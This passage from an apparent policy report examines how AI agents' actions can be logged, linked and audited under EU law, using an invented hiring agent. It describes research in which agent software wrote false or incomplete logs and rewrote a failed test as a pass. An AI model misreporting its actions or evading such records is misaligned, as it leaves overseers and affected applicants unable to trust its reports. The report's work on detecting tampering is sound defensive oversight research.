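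Developers can deliberately break the links between records for security reasons. Splunk's *Application instrumentation recommendations* tells developers not to accept trace values from clients outside their own trust boundary, and suggests removing the trace headers at the firewall. The advice is sound, since an outsider could otherwise interfere with how a company records its own operations, but following it ends the trace where responsibility passes from one company to another.

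Companies can accept identifiers only from partners that have logged in. The agent software OpenClaw does this. According to its *Privacy and trace context*, an authenticated client can send a trace header, and OpenClaw then records its own work as a child of the client's operation. TrueFoundry reports that OpenTelemetry's newer conventions define how to pass the trace context through the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools. If a supplier accepts no header, the agent can at least log the number that the supplier returns, such as a mail server's message number. An investigator can then ask the supplier for the matching record, though the supplier may no longer have it or may refuse to share it.

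Some violations can't be detected from one agent's records alone. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank with one agent for its advisers and another for its traders, two groups that must not share confidential information with each other. The advisers' agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the traders' agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, and only someone who can see both records together would notice that confidential information may have reached the traders' agent. If the two agents belonged to different companies, perhaps nobody could see both records.

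### Linking agent sessions to an outcome

Even a complete trace is hard to use if nobody knows which trace to open. A rejected applicant, for example, has a letter but no trace identifier. Agentic Process Evidence, an October 2026 proposal by Kainan and Hershman, starts from the finished result and connects it to all the agent sessions that contributed to it.

Their main example is software development, where the result is a commit, a saved change to a program's code. The process has four steps:

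1. A collector outside the agent's reach saves a log of each session.
2. When a developer or an agent makes the commit, the collector creates a signed statement about it. The statement gives the address and a hash of each session log and names the person accountable for the work.
3. A registry stores the statement and the logs.
4. Before the new code goes into use, another program checks the statement, and blocks the code if the statement is missing or a log no longer matches its hash.

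The collector makes the link at the end because the result often has no identifier when the first session begins. The registry also allows searches in the other direction. If a search tool turns out to be compromised, a company can find every session that used it and every result those sessions affected. For a screening agent, that would produce a list of applicants whose rankings need review.

The proposal is harder to apply to hiring than to programming. A commit has a unique identifier and a clear moment of creation, but an employer may reject someone by never replying, so the employer would first have to create a record of each decision. If one session log covers several results, the proposal requires a separate statement for each. The screening run would therefore need 400 statements, or only one if the whole ranking is treated as one result. A single statement is simpler, but it would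 link an applicant's case to the whole run rather than to the 30 steps that concern that person.

The format also leaves important links optional. A session log need not identify the session that started it, and the statement need not include a trace identifier. Two companies could both use the format correctly, yet only one might be able to show how its agents delegated work. Sessions that never reached the collector do not appear. If a recruiter asked a private chatbot for an opinion and typed the answer into the ranking, for example, that session would be missing.

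Kainan and Hershman describe how the parts would work but report no results from a working system. Their employer, JFrog, has a commercial interest in such records. Nobody has yet published evidence on how often the links would be complete in daily use, or how much work they would save an investigator. An employer could apply the basic idea without JFrog's products by putting the applicant's number in every log entry and the run's trace identifier in every applicant's file.

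## How to tell whether a log is complete and unaltered

A rejected applicant who obtains the full trace for application no. 138 still has to decide whether to believe it. Three things can be wrong with a log:

- someone has changed an entry since the program wrote it, for example a score of 61 that used to be 71;
- an entry is missing, because someone deleted it or because the program never wrote it;
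- an entry was false from the start, for example "page read" for a page that never loaded.

People often use "integrity" for all of this. CEN-CENELEC's logging draft of May 2026 defines it as "accuracy and completeness". A narrower meaning, that nobody has changed an entry since the program wrote it, is more useful in practice because the usual technical protections secure that property best.

### A hash chain with three entries

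A hash, or short code computed from a text, comes out completely different if one character changes, and nobody can feasibly construct another text with the same hash. In a hash chain, the program computes each entry's hash from the entry's content together with the hash of the entry before it. Here are three entries from the screening log, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
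|---|---|---|---|
| 4,116 | Open the second link | 5d20 | a91f |
| 4,117 | None: the page did not load | a91f | 3c7e |
| 4,118 | "Last job not confirmed" | 3c7e | e048 |

Suppose the provider wants to hide the fault and changes entry 4,117 to "page loaded". An inspector who recomputes the hash of that entry gets, say, 77b2 instead of 3c7e. If the provider deletes the entry instead, entry 4,118 refers to a hash that no remaining entry has.

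But the provider can also recompute every hash from 4,117 onwards. For 12,000 entries this takes a fraction of a second, and the new chain is as consistent as the old one. Cutting off the end of the log is even easier, since a chain that stops at 4,116 is still valid. An inspector can detect either change only by using a hash that someone else has kept. If the employer received e048 on the day of the run, the provider cannot construct a different history that leads to the same hash.

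### Signatures, append-only storage and outside timestamps

A log is signed with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows who vouched for the record in its present form, but not that the record is complete or true. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge this limit for the signed statements they propose. A provider usually holds the key for its own log, so it can rewrite the log and sign it again.

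Append-only storage accepts new entries but refuses changes and deletions. This stops the agent and most employees, but rarely an administrator with full control of the machine. (It also makes it difficult to erase personal data on request.)

To get an outside timestamp, the logging program sends its latest hash to an independent service, which returns a signed confirmation of the hash and the time. The service receives no data about applicants. If the program sends a hash every ten minutes, the provider can secretly rewrite at most the last ten minutes of the log.

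| Protection | Has an entry changed? | Has someone deleted an entry? | Was the entry true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Detectable if an outsider holds a later hash | Detectable on the same condition | No help |
| Signature | Detectable unless the culprit has the key | Only if the signature covers the whole log | No help |
| Append-only storage | Prevented, except for administrators | Prevented, except for administrators | No help |
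| Outside timestamp of the latest hash | Detectable for anything before the timestamp | Detectable for anything before the timestamp | No help |

None of the four can reveal an event that the program never logged.

### Intact logs that are wrong

*Hearsay* describes a direct test of this weakness. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and then made the agent's software write false logs. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs.

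Logs can also be wrong by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model's output contained three calls, the program rejected the output, prompted the model for a single call, and logged neither the output nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the logs of 19 out of 28 runs with GPT-5.5 lacked tool calls that the model had made, though each log looked complete. A screening agent with the same fault might log one web search for an applicant when the model had requested three.

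The researchers judged 33 of 365 unaltered logs misleading, and SWE-agent had written nearly all of these. Most agent software may therefore log fairly well, but someone reading a single log cannot tell whether it is misleading. None of the 16 frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software. A language model made that assessment from the source code, and a model from another company reached the same result for 15 of the 16.

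Reading the log closely helps less than one might hope. The researchers altered 115 logs in one place each and asked models and people which logs were altered:

| Reader | Altered logs it called altered | Unaltered logs it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

The alterations were careful enough that another model had already failed to tell them from the originals side by side. Clumsy edits would be easier to spot, but an employer who altered a log when facing a discrimination claim would presumably be careful too.

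False entries also occur outside experiments. According to Kainan and Hershman, an independent review that Greenblatt (2026) helped write found that agents' transcripts from a 2026 incident recorded some tool calls incorrectly.

### Claims that the agent's own log cannot settle

An employer may want to assure applicants that "a person approves every invitation". According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a claim like this can be checked only if it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The records must also be obtainable.

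For the screening agent, the claim could become "Every invitation the agent sent from 13 to 17 March 2028 had the HR manager's prior approval under version 6 of the hiring policy." The records would be the agent's log, the approvals stored on the company's authorisation server (which issues permissions), and the mail server's list of deliveries. The verdict is "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

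Zhao argues that agents make three conditions necessary before anyone can call such a claim supported:

1. **Coverage.** An auditor must be able to rule out unlogged violations, normally by comparing the log with a record that the agent does not write.
2. **Authorisation.** An independent record must show that a person approved this particular action, including details such as the recipient. A click in the agent's own chat window is too little, because the agent's software writes the record of it.
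3. **Completeness as well as integrity.** The auditor must check for missing entries separately, even if every signature is valid.

The proofs all compare two possible histories that leave the same records. In the first, the agent sends 12 invitations, all with approval. In the second, it sends the same 12 and then a thirteenth that nobody approved, which it leaves out of its log. The two logs are identical, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict for both. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. Signing the log or sending its hashes to an outsider doesn't help, because the signatures would be valid and the hashes the same in both cases.

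The same argument applies to authorisation. If the agent's software is the only source of approval records, those records can be identical whether the HR manager approved an email or never saw it.

The mail server's list shows 13 deliveries instead of 12. If the agent sent the extra email and a complete list of approvals contains none for it, that email contradicts the claim, however good the other records are. Supporting the claim takes much more, since the auditor has to match every delivery with an approval. If the list of approvals is lost, the auditor can't tell whether there was a violation, because the approval may have existed.

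Shared accounts can make this comparison unreliable. If HR staff and the agent both send emails from the jobs mailbox, a staff member may have written the thirteenth invitation. Giving the agent its own account would be an easy way to avoid this.

The proofs are simple and depend on two assumptions. Zhao assumes that the company under audit may leave actions out of its log but never records an action that didn't happen. The false entries in *Hearsay* show that software can do both, so an auditor should also look for log entries with no counterpart elsewhere, as Zhao recommends. Zhao also treats a mail server as independent if a different team in the same company runs it. That works against a faulty agent or a careless developer, but not against an employer whose management wants to hide discrimination and can give orders to both teams.

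Zhao's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because an agent that bypasses the mail server leaves no trace there either. The paper's worked example uses constructed records, and nobody has yet tested the method on a real company.

### Three places to record an action

A second record can come from a gateway, a program that all of the agent's tool calls or model requests must pass through, or from the service that receives the call. For an interview invitation, the options compare like this:

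| Where | What the record can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's software | The instruction, the CV, the ranking, the approval and the call | Whatever the software drops or misreports |
| Gateway | The call as sent, its arguments and the reply, including calls the gateway blocked | Calls that take another route; most of the reasons for a call |
| Mail server | That an email arrived at the server, when, and for whom | Why the agent sent it; everything the agent did elsewhere |

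Only the agent's own software can record the whole task, so its log is still needed to explain a decision. The other two are for checking it. Kainan and Hershman allow recording through either the agent software's own event signals or a gateway, which has the advantage of not relying on the software to report events.

A gateway is useful for checking completeness only if the agent can't bypass it. It would not record connections made by the licence-checking tool described earlier, which connects directly to a register. *Hearsay* closed this gap in its last main set of runs by confining each agent to a network whose only exit was the recording program, and no other outside connection succeeded.

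They recorded the traffic between the agent's software and the model, and also the processes the agent started and the files it changed. They then compared the record of processes and files with the agent's log in both directions. With all rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It didn't mistake anything in the 84 unaltered logs for an invention, though it did find real omissions by SWE-agent in 15 of them. The comparison did far better than models and people did by reading.

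The comparison takes some work to set up. In an earlier set, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. Most of these false alarms occurred because the agent's software can legitimately log a final result that it never sends to the model. After the researchers added exceptions, the comparison flagged only one unaltered log. The tasks were short programming jobs of at most seven minutes on a controlled machine. A hiring agent's actions are spread over several companies' servers, so the comparison would be harder to arrange.

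A single gateway may not be enough, as one experiment shows. The researchers had the agent's software change a failed test result to a pass before sending it to the model. The log and the copy of the model traffic then both contained the false result. Only the record of processes showed that the test had failed, and it did so in all 11 cases. Similarly, if a screening agent's software gave the model a doctored CV, a gateway between the two would record the doctored version, so the auditor would also need the original application.

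A company that runs the gateway could still alter the gateway's records. For model traffic, the model's maker may have a copy. The researchers retrieved such copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the second record exactly. Such a copy would be valuable in recruitment, because a score leaves no trace on a mail server. If the employer changed both the agent's log and the gateway's records, the copy held by the model's maker might be the only remaining evidence that applicant no. 138 scored 61.

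### An agent on a personal computer

If the agent runs on a recruiter's laptop, the same person controls the agent, the log and perhaps the only backup. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of everything an agent does on their own hardware, and presents PunkGo, a program meant to provide it.

PunkGo runs separately from the agent and is the only program meant to write to the log. The agent submits each action to PunkGo, which checks whether the agent has permission and enough budget left, and then adds an entry. The user can require approval for certain actions, and PunkGo logs both the request and the answer. If the user refuses, PunkGo deducts a fifth of what the action would have used from the agent's budget, to discourage repeated requests.

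PunkGo's log uses a Merkle tree instead of a simple chain. PunkGo hashes every entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. The proof that an entry belongs to the log consists of only the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. In a log of 10,000 entries, that is 14 hashes of 32 bytes, or 448 bytes, and a proof for an entry in the screening run's log of 12,000 would be no larger. A recruiter could therefore give applicant no. 138 proof of an entry without handing over anyone else's. Browsers and website operators have long relied on similar trees to check the certificates that identify websites.

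On a fast desktop computer, logging an action took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and PunkGo handled about 400 actions per second. Logging would add roughly half a minute to the whole screening run. Producing a proof from 10,000 entries took 19 milliseconds. Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries because the program reloads all the hashes for every new entry, which becomes too slow. A recruiter's log would reach that size after about eight hiring rounds, although Zhang expects better programming to fix the problem.

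When Zhang changed an entry directly in the database, the proof for that entry failed, as it should. Several problems remain:

- **The user can rewrite everything.** Someone with full administrator rights can stop PunkGo, edit the database and build a new tree. Zhang explicitly leaves this case out.
- **Nobody outside holds the root.** PunkGo can export it in signed form, but it doesn't yet send it to anyone. Without an outside copy, a rebuilt tree looks genuine.
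- **Forbidden actions leave no entry.** In one test PunkGo rejected five such actions and logged none of them. Zhang argues that attempts use up the agent's budget, but by the paper's own account PunkGo rejects a forbidden action before it charges anything.
- **PunkGo records what the agent reports.** The agent runs a command itself and submits the result, and PunkGo checks only the format. It also doesn't confine the agent, so an action that the agent never submits is missing from the log.

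Because of the last point, PunkGo's log is "complete" only in a narrow sense. It records every action that the agent submits, has permission for and has the budget for, which falls short of Zhao's coverage condition.

The design makes most sense for users who want to protect themselves from their agent, since they have no reason to falsify the log. To protect a rejected applicant from the user, PunkGo would have to send its root to an outside timestamping service during the run, and someone would have to compare the log with the mail server's deliveries. The model company may also have copies of what the laptop sent it.

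The law requires a provider that sells a high-risk agent to build in logging wherever the agent runs, so Zhang is too pessimistic in writing that Article 12 assumes a central provider who controls the log. But no provider can guarantee that a log stored on someone else's laptop is complete and unaltered.

### What the law and the draft standards require

Article 12 of the Act requires automatic recording but doesn't mention tampering. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. That could cover a hacker who breaks into the agent, but probably not an employer that edits its own log. The fines for giving authorities misleading information cover an altered log, but only if someone can tell that it was altered.

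The international draft on logging treats the three properties unevenly:

| Provision in the 2025 draft | Force |
|---|---|
| Logs must accurately represent the events selected for logging | Requirement |
| The organisation must identify its requirements for protecting integrity and confidentiality | Requirement |
| Entries keep their integrity over time | Recommendation |
| Someone checks that log data is accurate, complete and free of tampering | Possible part of logging |

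A provider therefore has to consider integrity, but could conclude that password protection is enough. VDE adds that third parties who receive logs must guarantee the logs' integrity. This requirement would apply more clearly to an auditor than to the employer.

The European draft has a clause called "Log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy", but only its heading is public. If the clause requires integrity, which the draft uses to mean accuracy and completeness, a hash chain alone could not meet it. The provider would also need a way to find missing and false entries.

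Other rules are more explicit. Zhao quotes a September 2026 draft on identities for AI agents, from an IETF working group, under which audit records "MUST be tamper-evident". The draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty. ETSI's *Require tamper-evident audit logs for administrative actions affecting managed assets* is a proposal for a draft standard under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. It calls for a hash chain or an equivalent, but only for administrative actions such as changes to passwords or settings. ISO 27001, the general information security standard, requires logs to be protected against tampering and unauthorised access, in the version Bozho quotes in *Typical Workarounds For Compliant Logs*. A Swiss data protection rule, reproduced by the national authority, EDÖB, requires companies or public bodies that must log their processing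 of personal data to keep those logs separate from the system that processes it.

Tamper evidence is good practice for high-risk AI systems in the EU, but neither Article 12 nor the public parts of the two drafts expressly require it. An authority could still argue that the purpose of the log requires it. Under the European draft, traceability must allow an authority to *verify* how the system was operating, and an authority can verify little from a file that the employer could have rewritten.

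JTC 21 should state this openly in the final standard. A hash chain with regular outside timestamps costs little, and an assessor can test it by changing an entry, in addition to running the test that stops the logging service. For actions with serious consequences, the standard should also require the provider to name a second record that the agent does not write, as Zhao proposes. This second record would duplicate some of the applicants' data, but the copy can be small. To check whether the agent sent 12 invitations or 13, an auditor needs the message numbers, recipients and times, but not the CVs.

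## How long logs must and may be kept

A rejected applicant can use a log only while it still exists. Under the AI Act, companies must keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, while data protection law limits how long they may keep personal data. Within those limits, companies must work out the right period themselves.

### Six months is a minimum

Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control "for a period appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The July 2026 amendment did not change this rule, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows.

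A company therefore has to keep logs for at least six months and for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. Six months might be appropriate for exam-scoring software if students have to appeal within a few weeks, but it is hardly appropriate for recruitment software if a rejected applicant has years to bring a discrimination claim. A provider that sets all its products to delete logs after six months meets the first condition but may violate the second.

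The Act doesn't specify when the period starts. If it starts when the program writes each entry, an employer that takes eight months to fill a post could lose the entries about the first applicants before it has chosen anyone. Counting from the end of the hiring round avoids this.

Other laws can lengthen or shorten the period, and Article 26 itself sometimes requires deletion. Police who use facial recognition on recordings to search for a particular suspect generally need an authorisation, which they can request up to 48 hours late. If the request is rejected, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to that use, presumably even if the data are in a log less than six months old.

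Financial institutions such as banks must keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law. The Act sets no retention period for these logs, so the period depends on the financial law that applies. Taken literally, the rule covers every high-risk system a bank uses, so a bank that screened job applicants with an agent would have to keep the log with records meant for loans and trades.

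### Ten years for the documentation

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents, any decisions by notified bodies and the declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market.

Suppose the screening agent goes on the market on 10 January 2028 and ranks the 400 applicants on 13 and 14 March. The provider must keep the documentation until January 2038, but the six-month minimum for the log ends in September 2028. An inspector in 2030 might find a description of how the agent was supposed to log its work but no log entries about real applicants. Test logs would still be there because they are part of the technical documentation. The difference in retention periods makes some sense, since the documentation contains little personal data.

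### Harm that takes time to notice

CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard of May 2026 requires logs to be kept longer, "until the harm can be identified and attributed", if any hazardous situation that the provider has identified could cause irreversible harm. In recruitment, identifying and attributing harm can each take a long time. A rejected applicant does not learn that parental leave lowered the score, so the discrimination stays hidden. Even if an equality body later finds that people who took leave do worse, it still has to establish whether the agent, the employer's instruction or the HR manager's own choice was responsible.

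Six months can be too short, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 60 of the 400 applicants have a gap for parental leave, and the employer invites 12 applicants but none of those 60. If the gap made no difference and the applicants were otherwise alike, this would still happen about 14% of the time, so one hiring round proves little. It would happen in two such rounds only about 2% of the time, which would be a good reason to investigate. But if the employer hires every seven months and deletes each log after six, the first log is gone before the second round begins.

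The scores of all 400 applicants would reveal a pattern sooner than the 12 invitations would, and a bias monitor might reveal it within hours. The harm should count as identifiable only when the people affected, or an authority acting for them, can identify it, because the draft's definition of harm includes hidden harm and applicants can't see the monitor's alerts. Otherwise, a provider with such a monitor could argue that the harm "can be identified" on the day of the run, and that it only has to keep the log for the minimum period.

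The rule also needs an end date, since some harms may never be discovered and the provider can't keep logs forever. The last day an applicant could normally bring a claim is a sensible choice.

The standard doesn't cover the employer's own duties, but the retention period can still affect the employer through the instructions for use. If the provider states in them that the employer should keep hiring logs for five years, the employer has to take this seriously, because Article 26(1) requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions.

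### The upper limit

The storage limitation principle in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, allows an organisation to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. The principle sets no specific period, so national authorities publish advice on how long to keep data.

In its *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021), France's data protection authority, CNIL, recommends keeping most logs for between six months and a year. CNIL considers this usually long enough to detect a breach and find out who caused it, while limiting the data that someone could steal or misuse. An organisation that needs logs for internal checks can usually justify keeping them for up to three years if it shows a particular risk to people and has written procedures for investigations. Keeping logs any longer requires precise,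 documented reasons, such as a legal duty or the handling of legal disputes. CNIL repeated the range of six months to a year in its 2026 advice on web filters, according to Mondaq.

CNIL's recommendation on log retention suits an agent's step metadata much better than its full-content log. The recommendation concerns logs that record which employee opened, changed or deleted a file, mainly for security, and it advises against copying the file's contents into the log at all. An agent's full-content log consists largely of such copies, and the employer keeps it to explain a decision. Keeping that log for six months to meet the AI Act may therefore not satisfy CNIL.

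According to CNIL's table of retention periods for human resources, *Les durées de conservation des données à caractère personnel* (2026), employers keep a rejected candidate's file for five years after filling the post, as evidence in case of a discrimination claim. During that time the file belongs in a separate archive, which only specially authorised people may consult, occasionally and for a stated reason. L&E Global's *France* (2026), an English summary, says employers can keep rejected candidates' CVs in the active database for two years. In CNIL's table, that period applies only to candidates whom the employer wants to consider for future vacancies.

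The same table gives six months to a year for security logs of workers' activity on company systems. It doesn't mention AI agents, so an employer has to decide which line applies. The five-year line fits better, because the score and the material behind it helped determine who was rejected. An employer that deleted them after a year would keep the CV for another four years without a record of why it rejected the applicant.

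Even a five-year retention period can be too short. The French Labour Code article that CNIL cites gives victims of discrimination five years to bring a claim from the time the discrimination comes to light, which may be long after the employer filled the post.

### Periods set for other purposes

The EU's new Product Liability Directive limits how long people can claim compensation for damage caused by defective products, which now include software. California requires employers to keep the data behind automated hiring decisions. Their periods differ from those above in starting point as well as length:

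| Rule | Period | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: logs | Appropriate to the purpose, at least 6 months | Not specified |
| AI Act: documentation | 10 years | System goes on the market |
| France: rejected candidates' files | 5 years | Employer fills the post |
| Product liability: time to sue | 3 years | Injured person knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is liable |
| Product liability: final cut-off | 10 years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to emerge | Product goes on the market |
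| California: hiring data | At least 4 years | Creation of the record or the personnel action, whichever is later |

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Its list of compensable damage does not include discrimination, so a rejected applicant could rely on the directive only in unusual cases, such as medically recognised psychological harm. The directive matters more for an agent that helps doctors choose a treatment. The 25-year cut-off mentioned in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* would apply if a patient's injury took many years to appear.

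Neither liability period obliges anyone to keep a log, but a manufacturer that deletes early takes a risk. A court can order it to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, and must presume that the product was defective if it fails to do so. A log that the manufacturer lawfully deleted years ago is no longer at its disposal. However, the court must also presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely and the case is too complex for the patient to prove it. The manufacturer may rebut this presumption, but the deleted log might have been its best evidence.

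A limitation period alone is also a weak justification for keeping logs. CNIL's logging recommendation warns organisations not to base retention of access logs solely on the time limit for prosecuting misuse of the data. An employer should be able to explain how each part of the log would help settle the claims it expects.

California's four-year rule has applied since 1 October 2025 (California Civil Rights Council, *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination*, 2025). The previous period was two years. The new rule covers data that an automated system uses or produces, and data used to customise the system for a particular employer (Data Protection Report, *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements*, 2025). For the screening agent, this would probably include the CVs, web pages,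 summaries and scores. The four years run from the later of two possible starting dates (*AI and Employee Data*, 2026), which prevents records from expiring during a long search for candidates.

The California rule applies to any system that makes or assists a hiring decision, even if it was built for another purpose. An employer that ranks applicants with a general-purpose agent therefore has to keep the data, even if the provider's terms forbid using the agent for hiring. The same employer might have no logging duty under the AI Act.

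### A schedule for the screening run

Suppose the employer is in France and fills the post on 15 May 2028. CNIL's advice and the AI Act's minimum could then lead to this schedule:

| Part of the log | Keep until | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Content behind the scores: CVs, web pages, summaries, scores | 15 May 2033 | Employer, after an export from the provider |
| Other content, such as general pages about the job market | 14 September 2028 | Provider |
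| Step metadata | 15 May 2033; provider's copy until 14 March 2029 | Employer and provider |
| Approvals and permissions | 15 May 2033 | Employer |
| Integrity proofs | Deletion of the last entry they protect | Employer, with copies of the latest hashes held outside |

The provider also keeps its own copy of the content behind the scores until 14 September 2028, because Article 19 applies to any log under its control. It keeps the metadata for a year to compare model versions and look for drift.

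The employer needs the metadata for as long as the content, because the metadata records the order of the steps. Without it, nobody could tell which of the archived web pages came before the score of 61. The metadata should identify applicants by number, with the list of names stored separately.

Approvals show who decided and what that person saw, so they should be kept with the evidence for the full five years. They are also data about the HR manager. CNIL warns that logs can reveal how employees behave at work. An employer that used the 40-second approval to rate her performance would be using the log for a different purpose.

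Deleting some content in September 2028 must not make the rest impossible to verify. If the hash chain covers the full text of every entry, an inspector can't recompute an entry's hash after its text is deleted. The program should hash each page separately and include only that hash in the chained entry. Kainan and Hershman's signed statement can outlast the session logs for the same reason, although a signature can't prevent anyone from deleting the logs. The employer should record the date of every deletion and the rule behind it, so that an inspector in 2033 can distinguish a scheduled deletion from a cover-up. The employer should also archive the public keys in case the provider stops publishing them.

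The restricted archive is a reasonable compromise between applicants' privacy and their ability to prove mistakes. This schedule keeps data about 400 people for five years, although few of them are likely to complain, and keeping only the scores and metadata would be better for privacy. But applicant no. 212, whom the agent confused with someone else, could then no longer prove the mistake, because the page about the other person would be gone. In a country where applicants have less time to sue, the employer should choose a shorter period. In California, it should not delete the "other content" after six months if the agent used it to rank anyone.

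If someone complains, the relevant entries need to be kept longer than the schedule allows. For security incidents, CNIL recommends in its table extracting the data, recording the extraction, and keeping the extracted data separate until the proceedings end. An employer can handle a hiring complaint the same way, but it should extract the other applicants' scores as well as the entries on the person who complained.

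### When the contract ends

If the agent runs on the provider's servers, the employer usually loses access to the log when its subscription ends, but the need for evidence continues.

Under the GDPR, a provider that runs the agent on the employer's behalf is normally a processor, which means it handles the applicants' data on the employer's instructions. When the service ends, the employer can choose whether the provider returns or deletes the data, but the provider must keep anything that EU or national law requires it to store, including the logs covered by Article 19 of the AI Act. If the contract ended on 30 June 2028, the provider would therefore export the log to the employer and keep its own copy until September, even if the employer wanted immediate deletion.

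An employer that closes its account without asking for an export could lose most of its evidence. The employer might argue that Article 26 covers only logs under its control, and that it no longer controls any. An authority is unlikely to accept this if the employer could have downloaded the logs before closing the account.

The contract should therefore set the terms for exporting the logs. Data Protection Report recommends that employers cover data retention or return in their vendor contracts. An agent's logs should be exported after every hiring round, in a format readable without the provider's software. The export should include the version records, the hashes and an explanation of the fields.

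Regular exports also protect the employer if the provider goes bankrupt. Article 18 requires member states to determine how the technical documentation will remain available to authorities in that case. Article 19 has no such provision for logs, so the screening agent's logs might be lost when the provider's servers shut down, even if its documentation is kept.

Article 19 doesn't bind the model company or the search engine, so the provider should ask for a retention period in its supply contracts. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such contracts. If a supplier insists on deleting its records after, say, 30 days, the provider should compare them with the agent's log before then and store the result.

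## Where logging conflicts with privacy rules

Data protection law limits how long a company may keep a log, what it may put in the log, who may read it and what they may use it for. These limits often conflict with the aim of reconstructing what an agent did.

### People who never used the agent

An ordinary server log is mostly about the person using the system. It might show their account name, a time and the name of the file they opened. An agent's log can also contain the text of the file, sometimes repeated many times. In one example from Kaptein and colleagues, an agent reads a customer database to prepare a report. The customers would appear in the agent's log even though they never dealt with it.

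In the screening run, the 400 applicants at least know that they applied. But if each CV names two referees, the log also covers up to 800 other people. The web pages add former colleagues, relatives and, for application no. 212, a stranger who shares the applicant's name. The model's summaries may add claims about these people that appear in none of the documents.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises several global technology companies for the EU, raised this problem on 4 December. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) warns that when someone connects an agent to their messages, the people who write to them probably don't know that the agent can read what they wrote.

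The GDPR generally requires a company to inform people even if it got their data from another source, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, apply this exception to some web scraping. An employer could argue the same for a colleague who appears on a web page. The argument is weaker for referees, because their contact details are in the CV. Applicants are easy to inform, and the job advertisement could explain that an agent will search the web for information about them and that a log will keep copies of what it finds.

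Limiting what the agent can access also keeps personal data out of the log. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, recommends that users set clear limits for agents, give them no permanent authorisations and review their memory and history, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026). But an employer should make sure that clearing the agent's memory doesn't also clear the log, or a recruiter could delete evidence during routine cleanup.

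### Two laws that refer to each other

Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force. An employer therefore can't defend a log that breaches the GDPR merely because high-risk systems must keep logs. The AI Act also requires logs to be kept for at least six months unless other law, "in particular" EU data protection law, provides otherwise.

The AI Act and the GDPR each seem to make an exception for the other. The AI Act requires a company to keep its logs unless the GDPR provides otherwise, while the GDPR lets people have their data erased unless EU or national law requires the company to process it.

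The most sensible reading is that a general principle such as data minimisation can't override the six-month minimum. If it could, the minimum would never be secure for a log about people, because the principle applies to all personal data. A specific legal rule that requires deletion could override it. The GDPR has more influence on the log's content, because Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't list what a recruitment log must contain. The AI Act requires a log and sets its purpose and minimum retention period, but leaves open whether the log may include the full text of every page the agent opened.

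The EDPB and the Commission are writing joint guidelines on how the two laws interact. In June 2026, *A view from Brussels*, a column by the IAPP, the privacy profession's main association, reported that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year. No draft appears to have come out by early December. The United Kingdom, which has its own version of the GDPR, is also at an early stage. According to Jameson's *Mind the gap*, the UK regulator published expectations for generative AI developers on 8 October but only a call for evidence on agents.

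The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments in a second omnibus, separate from the one that delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The amendments would narrow the definition of personal data and let companies refuse some requests for access. In late October 2026, IAPP still described further changes to both laws as likely. For now, companies have to design their logs for the current text.

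### Legal basis and reuse for training

Every use of personal data needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, and the obvious one for a mandatory log is legal obligation. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) accept this basis for a duty in another EU law, the Digital Services Act. Online platforms can rely on their duty to protect minors if they demonstrate that the processing is necessary and proportionate. That duty is about as general as Article 12 of the AI Act, which supports companies that rely on the same basis for their logs.

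Recital 63 of the AI Act says the Act should not be read as a legal ground for processing personal data unless it specifically provides one. A company could reply that Articles 19 and 26 specifically require it to keep logs. This argument is convincing for the entries needed for Article 12's purposes, but less so for extra detail the provider chose to add.

A private employer would normally rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis for keeping the extra detail, and for keeping logs in the years after the minimum period. This basis has three conditions: the employer or someone else must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the applicants' interests must not outweigh it. Defending a discrimination claim is a legitimate interest, but the employer still has to show why it needs each kind of content. For an agent outside the high-risk class, nearly the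 whole log may depend on this basis.

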